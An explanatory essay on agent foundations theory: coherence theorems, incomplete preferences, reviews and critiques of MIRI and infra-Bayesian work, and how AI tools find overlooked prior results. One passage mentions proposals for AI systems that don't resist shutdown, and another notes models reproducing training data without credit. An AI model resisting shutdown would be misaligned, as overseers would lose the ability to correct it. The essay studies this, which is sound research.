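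One reply was that these results still deserve the name "coherence theorems", because they derive a property of an agent from principles it follows. That may settle what to call them, but EJT is right that they don't show an agent must maximise utility to avoid losses.

A stronger response uses money pumps, sequences of trades that leave an agent worse off. Suppose an agent has A, and has no preference between A and B or between B and A−. It may swap A for B and then B for A−, ending up with A− when it could have kept A. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson gave arguments of this kind for all four axioms in a 2022 book.

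EJT answers that the agent's preferences permit these trades but don't require them. An agent can adopt the policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A, it refuses A− and keeps B. If the agent knows which trades are coming and can plan ahead, the policy never makes it act against its preferences. Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, so EJT concludes that they don't establish those axioms either. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts EJT's objection and credits Sami Petersen with a formal rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

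Meanwhile, in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), written with David Lorell, Wentworth withdrew the claim that the unanimous committee wastes nothing. Nate Soares had persuaded Wentworth that the members would gain by making a contract. The utilities in the table above come from Wentworth and Lorell's example, in which A is pepperoni pizza, A− is mushroom and B is anchovy.

Suppose the committee starts with A− or B, each half the time, and then receives a single offer to trade A− for B or B for A, depending on which it has. A different member vetoes each trade, so the members' average utilities stay at 1.5 and 2. If both agree in advance to give up these vetoes, the committee ends up with B or A, each half the time, and the averages rise to 2 and 2.5.

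If the committee instead starts with B three quarters of the time, giving up both vetoes would lower the second member's average from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a randomised contract. The first member always gives up the veto on moving from A− to B, and with probability one third the second gives up the veto on moving from B to A. The committee still has B three quarters of the time, but A replaces A− in the remaining quarter, and both members gain 0.25.

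Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with gaps in their preferences have reason to fill them, and so to become utility maximisers. They admit the argument is not fully rigorous. It assumes that the members share the same beliefs about future offers, and that they think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade.

The argument also depends on the veto rule. Suppose an agent has A− and knows it can swap A− for B and then B for A. Under the veto rule it keeps A−, but an agent that plans ahead can make both trades and finish with A without deciding that B is better than A−. Its choices would match the complete ranking A > B > A−, so part of the dispute is whether following a plan like this amounts to having complete preferences. An observer could tell the difference only if the agent chose differently when it met the same options in another sequence.

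johnswentworth (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, later offered an actual theorem, for a setting in which each action has a certain result and the agent values only the final state. By then the dispute had a practical side. EJT had proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down, which is what prompted Wentworth to write up the contract argument. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also defends a role for incomplete preferences, but deals with shutdown by giving an instruction to shut down absolute priority over every other task.

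## What have outside reviewers criticised, and what have the theorists answered?

Apart from EJT's attack on coherence theorems, which was about what old results prove, most outside criticism of agent foundations has been about whether the new results matter. In 2016 computer scientists reviewed several papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and were clearly impressed by only one. In 2023 David Matolcsi, who had trained in pure mathematics, judged infra-Bayesianism's guarantees weak. MIRI and Kosoy conceded some of these points, and newer theorems have answered a few of the others.

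### The reviews of 2016

Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, commissioned the reviews while deciding how much to give MIRI. Few people were clearly qualified to assess MIRI's work, so the funder asked for five noteworthy papers or results from the previous 18 months. It recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as external reviewers. It also used four technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei.

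Overall, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They generally didn't think solving the agenda's problems was crucial for safety. They also agreed the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Deep learning now underlies every leading AI system, which makes this doubt more relevant than it was in 2016.

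Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, a third of the yearly sum it had considered. This was still the largest grant MIRI had ever received (MIRI, 2016). In 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years. The grants are a poor measure of the quality of the research, because Open Philanthropy made the first one partly for other reasons, such as MIRI's early work in drawing attention to the alignment problem.

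The sample also had limits. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, so these weren't necessarily MIRI's best papers. One of the five items was logical induction, but no external reviewer saw it because MIRI hadn't written it up and wanted to keep it confidential, so the academics couldn't point out the forecasting theory that *Logical Induction* omits. Another item was an unfinished draft by Kosoy, which got very mixed reviews.

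Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine reviews of the finished papers. The external reviewers judged them as follows:

| Paper | Subject | How hard to reproduce | Use of earlier work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | Software that lets a formal logic reason about its own proofs | About 20 people had the background to start at once, and could finish in under a year | Good |
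| "Inductive Coherence" | Probabilities for mathematical statements | No estimate | One reviewer wanted a comparison with work on language identification, the other with work on proof complexity |
| "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" | Prediction when results may arrive very late | "A day or two" for a graduate student, or a couple of weeks for an expert and longer to write up correctly | The reviewers disagreed |

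The disagreement in the last row is the most useful evidence about citation. The paper considers a learner that predicts the results of computations, some of which take a very long time. Suppose the result from round n arrives eⁿ rounds late. After 1,000 rounds the learner has seen only six results, too few to tell which forecaster in its pool to trust. The paper therefore assumes a form of realizability, in which one forecaster in the pool always makes the best possible prediction from the available evidence, and proves that the learner's performance eventually matches that forecaster's.

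One external reviewer thought the MIRI researchers knew the literature but had misread part of it. They had described a 2013 paper by Joulani, György and Szepesvári as requiring bounded delays, when its theorem allows unbounded delays that grow more slowly than time. They had also missed a 2015 paper by Quanrud and Khashabi and rebuilt an existing framework in less clear notation. The other reviewer, though chosen for relevant expertise, knew of no other paper on unbounded delays and thought there was no prior work to draw on.

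The better-informed reviewer also found errors in the main proof. One step used a probability bound that holds only for a threshold fixed in advance, but the threshold in the proof depended on the data. Someone who chooses the threshold after seeing a total can always choose one that the total reaches. The reviewer expected that MIRI could repair the proof with considerable effort.

### MIRI's answer

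Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, conceded that neither "Inductive Coherence" nor the paper on delays was compelling on its own. The first gives probabilities that respect logic, so the probabilities of claims known to exclude each other never add up to more than 1. The second gives probabilities that follow observed patterns, such as the roughly equal frequency of each digit in π. The simplest methods for these two aims turned out to conflict, and trying to reconcile them led to logical induction. This is a good reason to have written both papers, but their value then depends on a result the external reviewers hadn't seen.

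The reviewer also thought the algorithm in "Inductive Coherence" was too slow to be of much use to a reasoner short of computing time. It takes double-exponential time, which means that the number of steps grows roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, or about 4 billion steps for n = 5 and 18 billion billion for n = 6. Soares replied that MIRI was starting from Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that no computer can run, so a method that a computer could run in principle was progress.

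A reviewer also asked for natural examples in which the new method succeeds and older ones fail. Soares agreed that the paper lacked them and offered one. Standard arithmetic has infinitely many axioms of a certain kind, and some earlier methods treat them as independent. If each had a probability of 0.9, the probability that a hundred of them were all true would be about 0.00003, and the probability for the whole infinite set would be zero. A reasoner that starts by giving the full set zero probability can never come to accept ordinary arithmetic.

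The bluntest comment was that the MIRI researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". Soares answered that they deliberately chose questions that didn't suit established methods, hoping to find "low-hanging fruit on strange branches". The examples, which included Löb's theorem and reflective oracles as tools for game theory, support his reply. But the paper on delays shows that this strategy is risky, because a problem that looks strange to researchers may already have a literature.

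MIRI had predicted that, without much more discussion, the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. They were unimpressed, but because MIRI expected this either way, their reaction is weak evidence of how much progress it had made.

### What a low regret bound leaves open

Matolcsi studied infra-Bayesianism for three and a half months on a fellowship, with Kosoy as mentor, and so is a well-informed critic but not a fully independent one. In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, Matolcsi (2023) asks what a learner's guarantees imply once it leaves the environments it was designed for. A less technical companion post reviews the whole programme, mostly critically.

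Classical theory can guarantee low regret in every environment within a suitable class, but the guarantee may not apply outside that class. Suppose a good action has a loss of 0 and a bad action has a loss of 1. An agent assumes that its observations are tosses of a coin with fixed odds. It plays the bad action as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and switches permanently to the good action when the pattern breaks. With a fair coin, it plays the bad action only twice on average, so its regret is low, but it plays the bad action forever if the observations always alternate.

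Some classical methods avoid this sort of failure. Matolcsi cites a 2011 paper by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about a sequence in which every second bit is 1 and the other bits may follow no computable pattern. They proved that a version of Solomonoff induction eventually learns to predict the regular bits. Diffractor and Vanessa used nearly the same example nine years later to motivate infra-Bayesianism. The theorem covers only prediction, though, not cases where an agent's actions might bring later rewards. Matolcsi agrees with the infra-Bayesians that such a simple lesson shouldn't need a difficult theorem.

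Infra-Bayesian hypotheses, which Matolcsi calls laws, help because they can be incomplete. In a version of Matolcsi's example with illustrative losses, observing a 1 gives the agent a loss of 3, observing a 0 gives no loss, and the bad action still gives a loss of 1. The world produces a 1 on every round whose number is square-free (not divisible by any square above 1), which is about 60.8% of rounds.

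The agent doesn't know this rule, but one of its laws is that rounds divisible by 4 or 9 always produce a 0. The other two thirds of rounds are unconstrained, so playing the good action has a worst-case average cost of 2/3 × 3 = 2. If the agent instead plays the bad action whenever it sees the square-free pattern, its average cost could be 0.608 × 3 + 1 ≈ 2.82, because the law allows that pattern. An agent with low regret under this law therefore can't have that habit, even though the law describes the world only roughly.

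The protection disappears when the agent has no law that explains enough of its good luck. Suppose its only hypothesis is that anything may happen, so the worst case is a loss of 3 every round. In a world that alternates between 0 and 1, an agent that responds by playing the bad action incurs a loss of 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 a round. The good action would reduce that to 1.5, but the agent's regret is still negative because 2.5 is below the benchmark of 3.

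Matolcsi illustrated this with an agent that knows a hot stove burns its hand. After enough unexplained good luck, a regret bound no longer rules out the agent touching the stove. Kosoy answered in the comments that touching the stove would be exploration, which every learner needs. Matolcsi objected that the agent had already explored the stove many times. Kosoy then accepted that the bound doesn't rule out touching it, but argued that a natural algorithm would do so only if some plausible hypothesis made it worthwhile.

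Kosoy looked for a stricter standard that would rule out touching the stove. One proposal required the agent to settle on a policy that stays optimal for the true hypothesis when a little noise is added. But a vague hypothesis and a more detailed one can both be true and recommend different policies. For example, suppose one action incurs 0.1 more loss than another. An agent that knows nothing about its environment should avoid that action, but a more detailed hypothesis might imply that the action prevents a loss of 1. Kosoy withdrew the proposal and tentatively concluded that an agent with enough hypotheses may have to touch the stove sometimes.

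Another suggestion was to add laws that limit the average loss from everything unrelated to the stove. Matolcsi asked what period the average should cover. If the period is fixed, longer and longer runs of good and bad luck can break every such law. If it is the agent's whole life, the agent may not be able to test the law in time. For example, a person would have to keep touching a stove for half a lifetime to check whether it stops burning people halfway through their lives.

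### What the newer theorems changed

Matolcsi complained in a companion review that infra-Bayesianism had many definitions but very few results that improved on classical theory. Kosoy's bandit bounds were unpublished at the time. Now that both those bounds and Appel and Kosoy's are out, the complaint is largely out of date.

The new bounds don't solve the stove problem, because they use the same worst-case benchmark. A bad habit that still beats the benchmark doesn't count against an agent, no matter how quickly the agent's regret falls.

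They also leave out traps, which Matolcsi considered the most serious gap in the standard theory of ideal agents. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors without knowing which leads to permanent reward and which to permanent loss. No learning rule can guarantee low regret, because the agent can't go back after choosing the wrong door. In the robust bandit game the same options are available every round, and in Appel and Kosoy's decision processes each episode starts afresh, so neither setting contains this problem.

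Matolcsi doubted that any realistic agent could hold enough laws to explain most of its good luck. Kosoy thought it natural to assume that a rich but manageable set of hypotheses exists, partly because simple deep learning algorithms succeed in so many areas. Kosoy and Pathak's fast learner gives some support to Kosoy's view, but their hardness results support Matolcsi's doubt.

### Worst cases, values and real minds

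Other forum readers have objected to worst-case reasoning itself. They argue that you might have a stroke in the next few seconds, but nobody plans around that. Defenders reply that an infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst only within each hypothesis and still assigns ordinary probabilities to the hypotheses.

For example, suppose an outing is worth 10 but carries some risk of an accident worth −100. The agent gives 95% probability to the hypothesis that the risk is at most 1%, and 5% to the hypothesis that it could be anything. In the worst case, the outing is worth 9 under the first hypothesis and −90 under the second, so the agent values it at 0.95 × 9 − 0.05 × 90 = 4.05 and goes out. An agent that took the worst case over both hypotheses would stay at home. The reply works as long as the agent has a hypothesis that limits the risk and gives it enough weight, but Matolcsi doubted that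 the agent could hold enough good hypotheses.

Matolcsi's strongest objection was to infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension of the theory that Kosoy discussed in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). In this extension, an agent's values depend on which computations the universe runs, and a person's experiences count as computations. Under its mathematics, no computation can have negative value, so an agent would accept an ice cream in exchange for creating people who suffer. The ice cream has positive value, and the suffering counts as zero at worst.

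Kosoy recognised this as the strongest objection to the framework. The best answer Matolcsi had heard was that resources are probably finite, so a region full of suffering would displace one full of happiness. The agent would then refuse the ice cream if it could use the same resources for something better. But this makes suffering bad only because it takes up resources, and Matolcsi thought an agent might still accept suffering as a means to a larger gain. Kosoy later wrote that every known solution required biting "a strange philosophical bullet". The regret bounds aren't relevant to this objection, because they concern rewards the agent observes, not the value of computations.

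Matolcsi also asked whether a theory of ideal agents would help anyone understand real ones. Napoleon had goals and changed his mind in response to evidence, but a better theory of optimal choice probably wouldn't have helped the British generals predict his movements. Matolcsi expected the first dangerous AI systems to be similarly messy. Kosoy guessed that one could still learn something by treating such systems as approximations of infra-Bayesian agents. The experiments so far can't settle this, because they tested agents that researchers had built to follow the theory.

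### How hard the theory is to read

adamShimi (2021), in *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, praised the intuitions in the original posts but found them very dense and hard to understand fully, mainly because the theory is so complex. Two years later Matolcsi reported Kosoy's estimate that only three people in the world fully understood the sequence. Two of them were presumably Kosoy and Appel.

In 2023 John Wentworth offered $500 for an explanation of infra-Bayesianism in the language of game theory, and others raised the prize to $1,480. No entry did exactly what Wentworth had asked. After about a month and a half, Wentworth paid 75% of the prize ($1,110) to Matolcsi for a non-technical explanation without mathematics. Wentworth called it the only introduction so far that presented the ideas in a significantly different way from the original.

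The prize shows that interested readers still wanted a better explanation nearly three years after the first posts. The request was natural, since credal sets are linked to zero-sum games, as Kosoy's thesis explained the following year. The prize's failure doesn't show that the translation was difficult, because game theorists may never have seen a small prize advertised on a forum.

### A learning theorist's questions

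Vinayak Pathak, who commented more recently, has written papers on learning theory and is probably Kosoy's co-author on the 2026 tractability paper. Pathak questioned the argument in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, a newer introduction to the theory, that an agent can't use a hypothesis that takes more computation than the agent can perform. The introduction calls this problem *irreflexivity*.

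Pathak's counterexample involves networks of points, some of which are joined by lines. A learner knows that an unknown function gives either the size of the largest group of points that are all joined to each other, or the size of the largest group in which no two points are joined. Both are very hard to compute for large networks. But the learner can ask about a network of ten points in which every pair is joined. The answer is 10 under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second, so one question identifies the function. Pathak concluded that the difficulty of learning should depend on the whole class of hypotheses, not on how hard each one is to compute.

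The example shows that a learner can identify a hypothesis without being able to simulate it in general. But an agent usually needs to do more than identify the hypothesis. Even when it knows which function is correct, it can't quickly compute the answer for a large new network, and it may need that answer to choose well. Pathak acknowledged that the example might use a different notion of learning from the one in the introduction.

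Pathak had also expected credal sets to play a different role. Instead of putting a set of distributions inside each hypothesis, one could use a set C of distributions over complete environments, and ask a policy π to keep the following quantity low:

max_{ζ∈C} E_{e∼ζ}[regret of π in e]

Suppose a policy has a regret of 10 in environment A and 50 in environment B, and C is the set of distributions that give B a probability between 0.2 and 0.4. The worst-case expected regret is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 50 = 26. If C contains only the distribution that gives B a probability of 0.3, the result is the ordinary Bayesian average, 22. If C contains every distribution, the result is the worst regret in any environment, 50.

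This definition connects two standard ways of measuring regret, and Pathak asked what results were known about it. It wouldn't replace the infra-Bayesian definition, because every environment e is still a complete description of the world. If the true environment isn't on the list, the guarantee again doesn't cover it.

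## What do the gaps cost each community?

The clearest harms to forum theorists are that they misjudged which of their ideas were new and got too little criticism from people who knew the older work. They also spent time on results that already existed, but nobody recorded how much. Academics have probably lost less so far, because they reached most of the shared results first. Their more likely loss is missing what forum theorists added later, which is hard to read without learning a new vocabulary.

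### Time, novelty and criticism on the forum

Diffractor and Vanessa report that the 2020 sequence took them five months, which is at most ten months of one person's work. The share that went into rederivation is unknown and could be small. The update rule that economists had published in 1993 met only one of their three starting requirements. The other two were that hypotheses which behave identically in every relevant way count as the same, and that the theory handle environments that predict the agent. Rebuilding existing work can also be quick. One of the 2016 reviewers thought a graduate student could reproduce MIRI's paper on delayed feedback in a day or two.

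Mistaken claims of novelty are easier to document. In 2019 Wentworth called incomplete preferences under uncertainty a wide-open problem, fifteen years after economists had solved part of it. A forum participant wrote that imprecise probability had no good update rule, and Kosoy corrected them. Such claims discourage other people from searching the literature, so a gap in one author's reading can spread to the whole forum.

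Theorists also lose the use of existing tools. Appel and Kosoy used the decision-estimation coefficient to improve on Kosoy's regret bound, which suggests how much a borrowed tool can help. There is no similar measure for tools that theorists left unused. But *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* never mentions robust Markov decision processes by name, so readers won't learn from it that operations researchers have had fast planning methods for them since 2005.

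The lack of expert criticism may have done the most harm. The reviewer who knew the literature on delayed feedback also found errors in MIRI's main proof. Forum writers mistakenly appealed to coherence theorems for more than a decade, although Aumann had questioned the crucial assumption, completeness, in 1962. Economists had argued for years about whether agents should be dynamically consistent, but the infra-Bayesians simply listed dynamic consistency as a requirement. They might have kept the requirement after reading the objections, but they would have had to defend it.

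### Results that academics may not notice

In 2021, the economist Kovach found no obvious way to extend maxmin preferences to choices over time, but a proposal had already been on the forum for a year. The proposal might not have satisfied Kovach, because it lets payoffs that are no longer possible affect the agent's choice, but economists could have examined it. Learning theorists also lack a published comparison between Kosoy's work on ambiguous labels and the later paper by Pour and colleagues, so readers must make their own.

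The forum work takes a lot of effort to read. Diffractor and Vanessa warn that their sequence introduces new concepts that build on one another and can't be read in one sitting. They later declared its notation obsolete, so early readers had to relearn part of it. An economist can't tell in advance which parts will be familiar, and even a cash prize for an explanation in the language of game theory didn't produce quite what its sponsor wanted.

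The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has since restated several of Kosoy's problems for academics in its research agenda, *Learning Theory*. One problem is to find an algorithm whose average regret shrinks to zero even if the environment contains irreversible traps and the true environment isn't among the learner's hypotheses. A learning theorist can understand that problem without any infra-Bayesian vocabulary. Other items still depend on terms that the agenda doesn't define, such as "string-machines" and "compositional polytope-MDPs".

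UK AISI also separates established problems from ones "where we are not aware of prior work". This is an easy way to prevent mistaken claims of novelty, because UK AISI acknowledges that its search may have been incomplete and invites readers to correct it.

### What a second derivation is worth

Rediscovery is common in every science. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that the historical record contains thousands of cases, some simultaneous and some years apart. He took them as a sign that discoveries become almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge has accumulated and enough people are working on a problem. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed about 150 cases in 1922. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, objects that such lists show only that independent discovery is possible, not how often it happens.

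Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, looked for multiple discoveries across more than 40 million journal articles, counting papers that independently displaced the same older reference. Displacement roughly means that later authors cited the newer papers instead of the older one. This measures whether papers play the same role, which they can do without proving the same theorem.

Li and colleagues' results support Merton's view that breakthroughs usually have several discoverers, but they don't fit the Poisson distribution he used to model the number of discoverers. That model assumes discoverers arrive at random and independently, so if ideas had one discoverer on average, only about 1 in 270 would have five or more. Li and colleagues found a long tail instead, with some ideas having far more discoverers than the model predicts. Maximin over a set of probabilities may be one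 of these ideas, since statisticians, philosophers and economists all proposed it between 1951 and 1989.

According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton also saw a benefit in multiple discoveries, which he thought make it more likely that others will take up a discovery promptly. The forum posts had this effect on a small scale. Aryal and colleagues learned the update rule from them and wrote a working program, although economists had published the rule 33 years earlier.

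Rederiving a result can also teach people things that reading about it would not. One of the two founders of infra-Bayesianism later wrote that the Nirvana trick had begun as a "weird hack that happens to work" but now followed naturally from more elegant mathematics. A-measures, another useful by-product, make repeated updating easier than the 1993 recipe does, and someone who had found that recipe first might not have developed them.

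Agreement between two derivations is also some evidence that both are right. Suppose each has a 5% chance of containing a serious mistake, and the mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one derivation is sound is 1 − 0.05² = 99.75%. If a correct result is worth 100, the first derivation contributes 95 in expectation and the second adds 4.75, a twentieth as much.

Shared assumptions reduce this further. Suppose both derivations assume that agents should judge a plan by its worst case, and this assumption has an 80% chance of being good. One derivation is then worth 0.8 × 95 = 76, and the second raises the total to 79.8. Further derivations from the same assumption can't raise it above 80. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule and the infra-Bayesian update both evaluate acts by their worst case, so their agreement supports the algebra but isn't evidence that agents should reason this way.

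Even this modest benefit depends on someone noticing the match. Until Kosoy named the 1993 paper, the two derivations gave readers no more confidence than one would have. Merton also describes what can happen when nobody connects the repetitions. Many people discovered the idea of multiple discovery over several centuries, but most of them repeated it without taking it further. Merton thought social scientists had avoided the subject partly because it is painful, since few scientists react calmly to learning that their long, hard work led "only" to a rediscovery.

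### When a search is worth the effort

A theorist who has a new problem can derive a solution or look for an existing one. In a simple model, searching pays when

p · s > c + t

where p is the chance that a usable result exists, s is the effort it would save, c is the cost of the search and t is the cost of translating the result. The numbers below are invented. They assume that a search in familiar vocabulary always finds an existing result, and that one in unfamiliar vocabulary takes twice as long and finds it half the time.

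| | Familiar vocabulary | Unfamiliar vocabulary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that a usable result exists | 30% | 30% |
| Chance that the search finds it | 100% | 50% |
| Effort saved | 40 days | 40 days |
| Cost of search | 3 days | 6 days |
| Cost of translation | 5 days | 10 days |
| Expected saving | 12 days | 6 days |
| Total cost | 8 days | 16 days |

The theorist should search in the first case and start deriving in the second, even though the older result is equally likely to exist.

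The model slightly understates the value of searching, because a theorist has to translate only what the search finds. If q is the chance of finding a usable result, a better test is whether q · (s − t) > c. With familiar vocabulary, the expected saving is 0.3 × 35 = 10.5 days, against 3 days of searching. With unfamiliar vocabulary, the expected saving is 0.15 × 30 = 4.5 days, against 6 days of searching, so the search still loses 1.5 days on average.

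That calculation includes only the theorist's own time. Suppose a citation to the older work would also save each later reader two days. The search has a 15% chance of producing that citation, so each reader adds 0.3 days to the search's expected value, and five readers are enough to offset the theorist's loss. An author can therefore have good reason to leave a citation gap that wastes the community's time.

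Vocabulary also matters when a computer does the searching. *Does My Embedding Reflect That A = B?* (Ye, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that similar ones can be found quickly, on 270 pairs of equivalent mathematical statements from neighbouring subfields. In one pair, one statement defines the identity map through the elements of a set and the other through arrows between objects. The best existing model ranked the equivalent statement first only 25% of the time, and it mostly grouped statements by subfield rather than meaning. It placed the match among its top twenty results 89% of the time, so a patient reader would usually have found it, but the collection had only 540 statements and a real library has millions.

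### Forgotten answers to Erdős problems

In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson described a loss he called "undiscovered public knowledge". Some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous. Others reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, tend to have unusually viscous blood. Hardly anyone read both sets of papers, so nobody had proposed fish oil as a treatment until Swanson did. The problem was that each group had half of an idea, rather than that both had found the same thing.

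AI systems now find both kinds of connection. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) describes a case like Swanson's. While working on a problem in statistics, several mathematicians had proved that, for any suitable convex set of possible scores on several criteria, a short list of options comes within a fixed factor of every possibility on every criterion. GPT-5 pointed out that researchers in multi-objective optimization had studied nearly the same kind of list since 2000, under the name "approximate Pareto set". The older work considered lists that come as close as one likes, so the mathematicians extended their theorem to cover those. For convex problems, the new version removed a factor from the classical bound on the list's length.

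The larger body of evidence comes from the problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. Thomas Bloom maintains a database of more than a thousand of them, where "open" often means only that someone looked for a solution online and didn't find one. Bubeck and colleagues report that GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems that the database listed as open. These solutions had escaped notice for various reasons:

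- Erdős and a co-author had posed one problem in a 100-page paper with about 700 citations, far too many to check by hand.
- A 1984 paper solved another as a special case of a theorem about a broader class of functions, without mentioning Erdős or the problem.
- The solution to a third was a side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German.

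Between October 2025 and February 2026, AI tools helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column, mostly through literature search, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, tried to solve problems as well as look up existing solutions. They gave Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia all 700 problems then open in the database. It produced 13 correct answers to the questions Erdős had meant to ask. Eight of those answers were already in the literature, and for three of the eight, Aletheia had apparently worked out its own solution before people found the earlier one.

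The longest and hardest step was checking whether the answers were new and addressed the intended problems. The number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to five during that step. Feng and colleagues think people may have found even those five before and not thought them worth publishing. One of the eight older solutions was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seemed not to know that Erdős had asked the question.

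The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives later counts from a community list that runs through June 2026. The list records AI literature searches for 77 problems. It also includes 57 problems on which AI worked largely alone and nobody has identified comparable literature, and 24 where people found such literature afterwards. The categories overlap and the list includes failed and partial attempts, so these aren't success rates. But they show that a thorough check often finds earlier work on results that seemed new.

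### Whether search is still the bottleneck

If someone can state a result precisely, finding it is no longer the main difficulty. Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, tested seven AI agents on 40 mathematical problems that had been solved earlier that year. No agent solved more than 7 without web access, but the best solved 27 with it, nearly always by fetching the published solution. Search tools have improved too. *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems* (2026) describes one that looks for individual theorems instead of whole papers, though such a tool helps academics find forum results only if it indexes forum posts.

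In the invented example, suppose AI cuts the time needed to search in unfamiliar vocabulary to half a day and finds the result 80% of the time. The expected saving is then 0.3 × 0.8 × 30 = 7.2 days, so the search is clearly worthwhile. But if translation took 38 of the 40 days saved, the expected saving would be only 0.24 × 2 = 0.48 days, slightly less than the half day spent searching.

Earlier work is harder to find in agent foundations than for the Erdős problems because researchers often don't have a precise statement to search for. In 2020 Diffractor and Vanessa began with posts whose mathematics turned out not to work, and much of their task was finding the right definition. They could still have asked for a dynamically consistent way to update a set of probabilities, which is close to how economists would have described the problem.

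A known result can also be hard to recognise in an unfamiliar form. In *TREAT*, Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026) disguised well-known theorems by rewriting their conditions, for example changing "a is at most b" to "there is some s ≥ 0 for which b = a + s". They used only theorems that all six tested models had reported knowing. The best model, GPT-5.4 Pro, named the right theorem in 61% of cases, gave a wrong name in 21% and found no match in 18%. A researcher who treats a failed AI search as proof of novelty could therefore be misled.

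Translation can also introduce errors. *Objects Without Morphisms* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on restating theorems in the vocabulary of a neighbouring subfield. When the new vocabulary was more general, 61% of the restatements covered more cases than the original. For example, every vector space has a basis, but modules, which generalise vector spaces, may not. A translator who replaces "vector space" with "module" must add that the module is "over a field". The most capable model made this kind of mistake least often. Telling a model to state every necessary condition helped, but it then also included conditions that the narrower vocabulary already implied.

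The comparisons between infra-Bayesianism and economics depend on specific conditions. For example, the 1993 rule matches the infra-Bayesian update only if the agent fills in the payoffs of its own plan. A translation that left out this condition would be false, even though it would sound right.

Deriving results is also getting cheaper, which weakens the case for searching. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) estimates that solving an open Erdős problem cost about $10,000 on average, at $300 an attempt and a 3% success rate. *From Solvers to Research* reports that most of the 372 families of mathematical results OpenAI released in October 2026 took ChatGPT Pro an average of three hours of computation. If a model can derive a theorem in an afternoon, spending ten days translating it from another field saves no time. Theorists would then search mainly to give credit and to learn what objections experts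 had already raised.

AI may also create new citation gaps. Feng and colleagues warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training data without naming the source. Bubeck and colleagues describe a case in which Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 about a coding theory problem that had interested them for years. It eventually proved half the answer, and they found the other half themselves. They then learned that Noga Alon had posted the full answer nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5's proof was the same as his. When someone asked GPT-5 Pro afresh for information about the question, it named Alon's paper.
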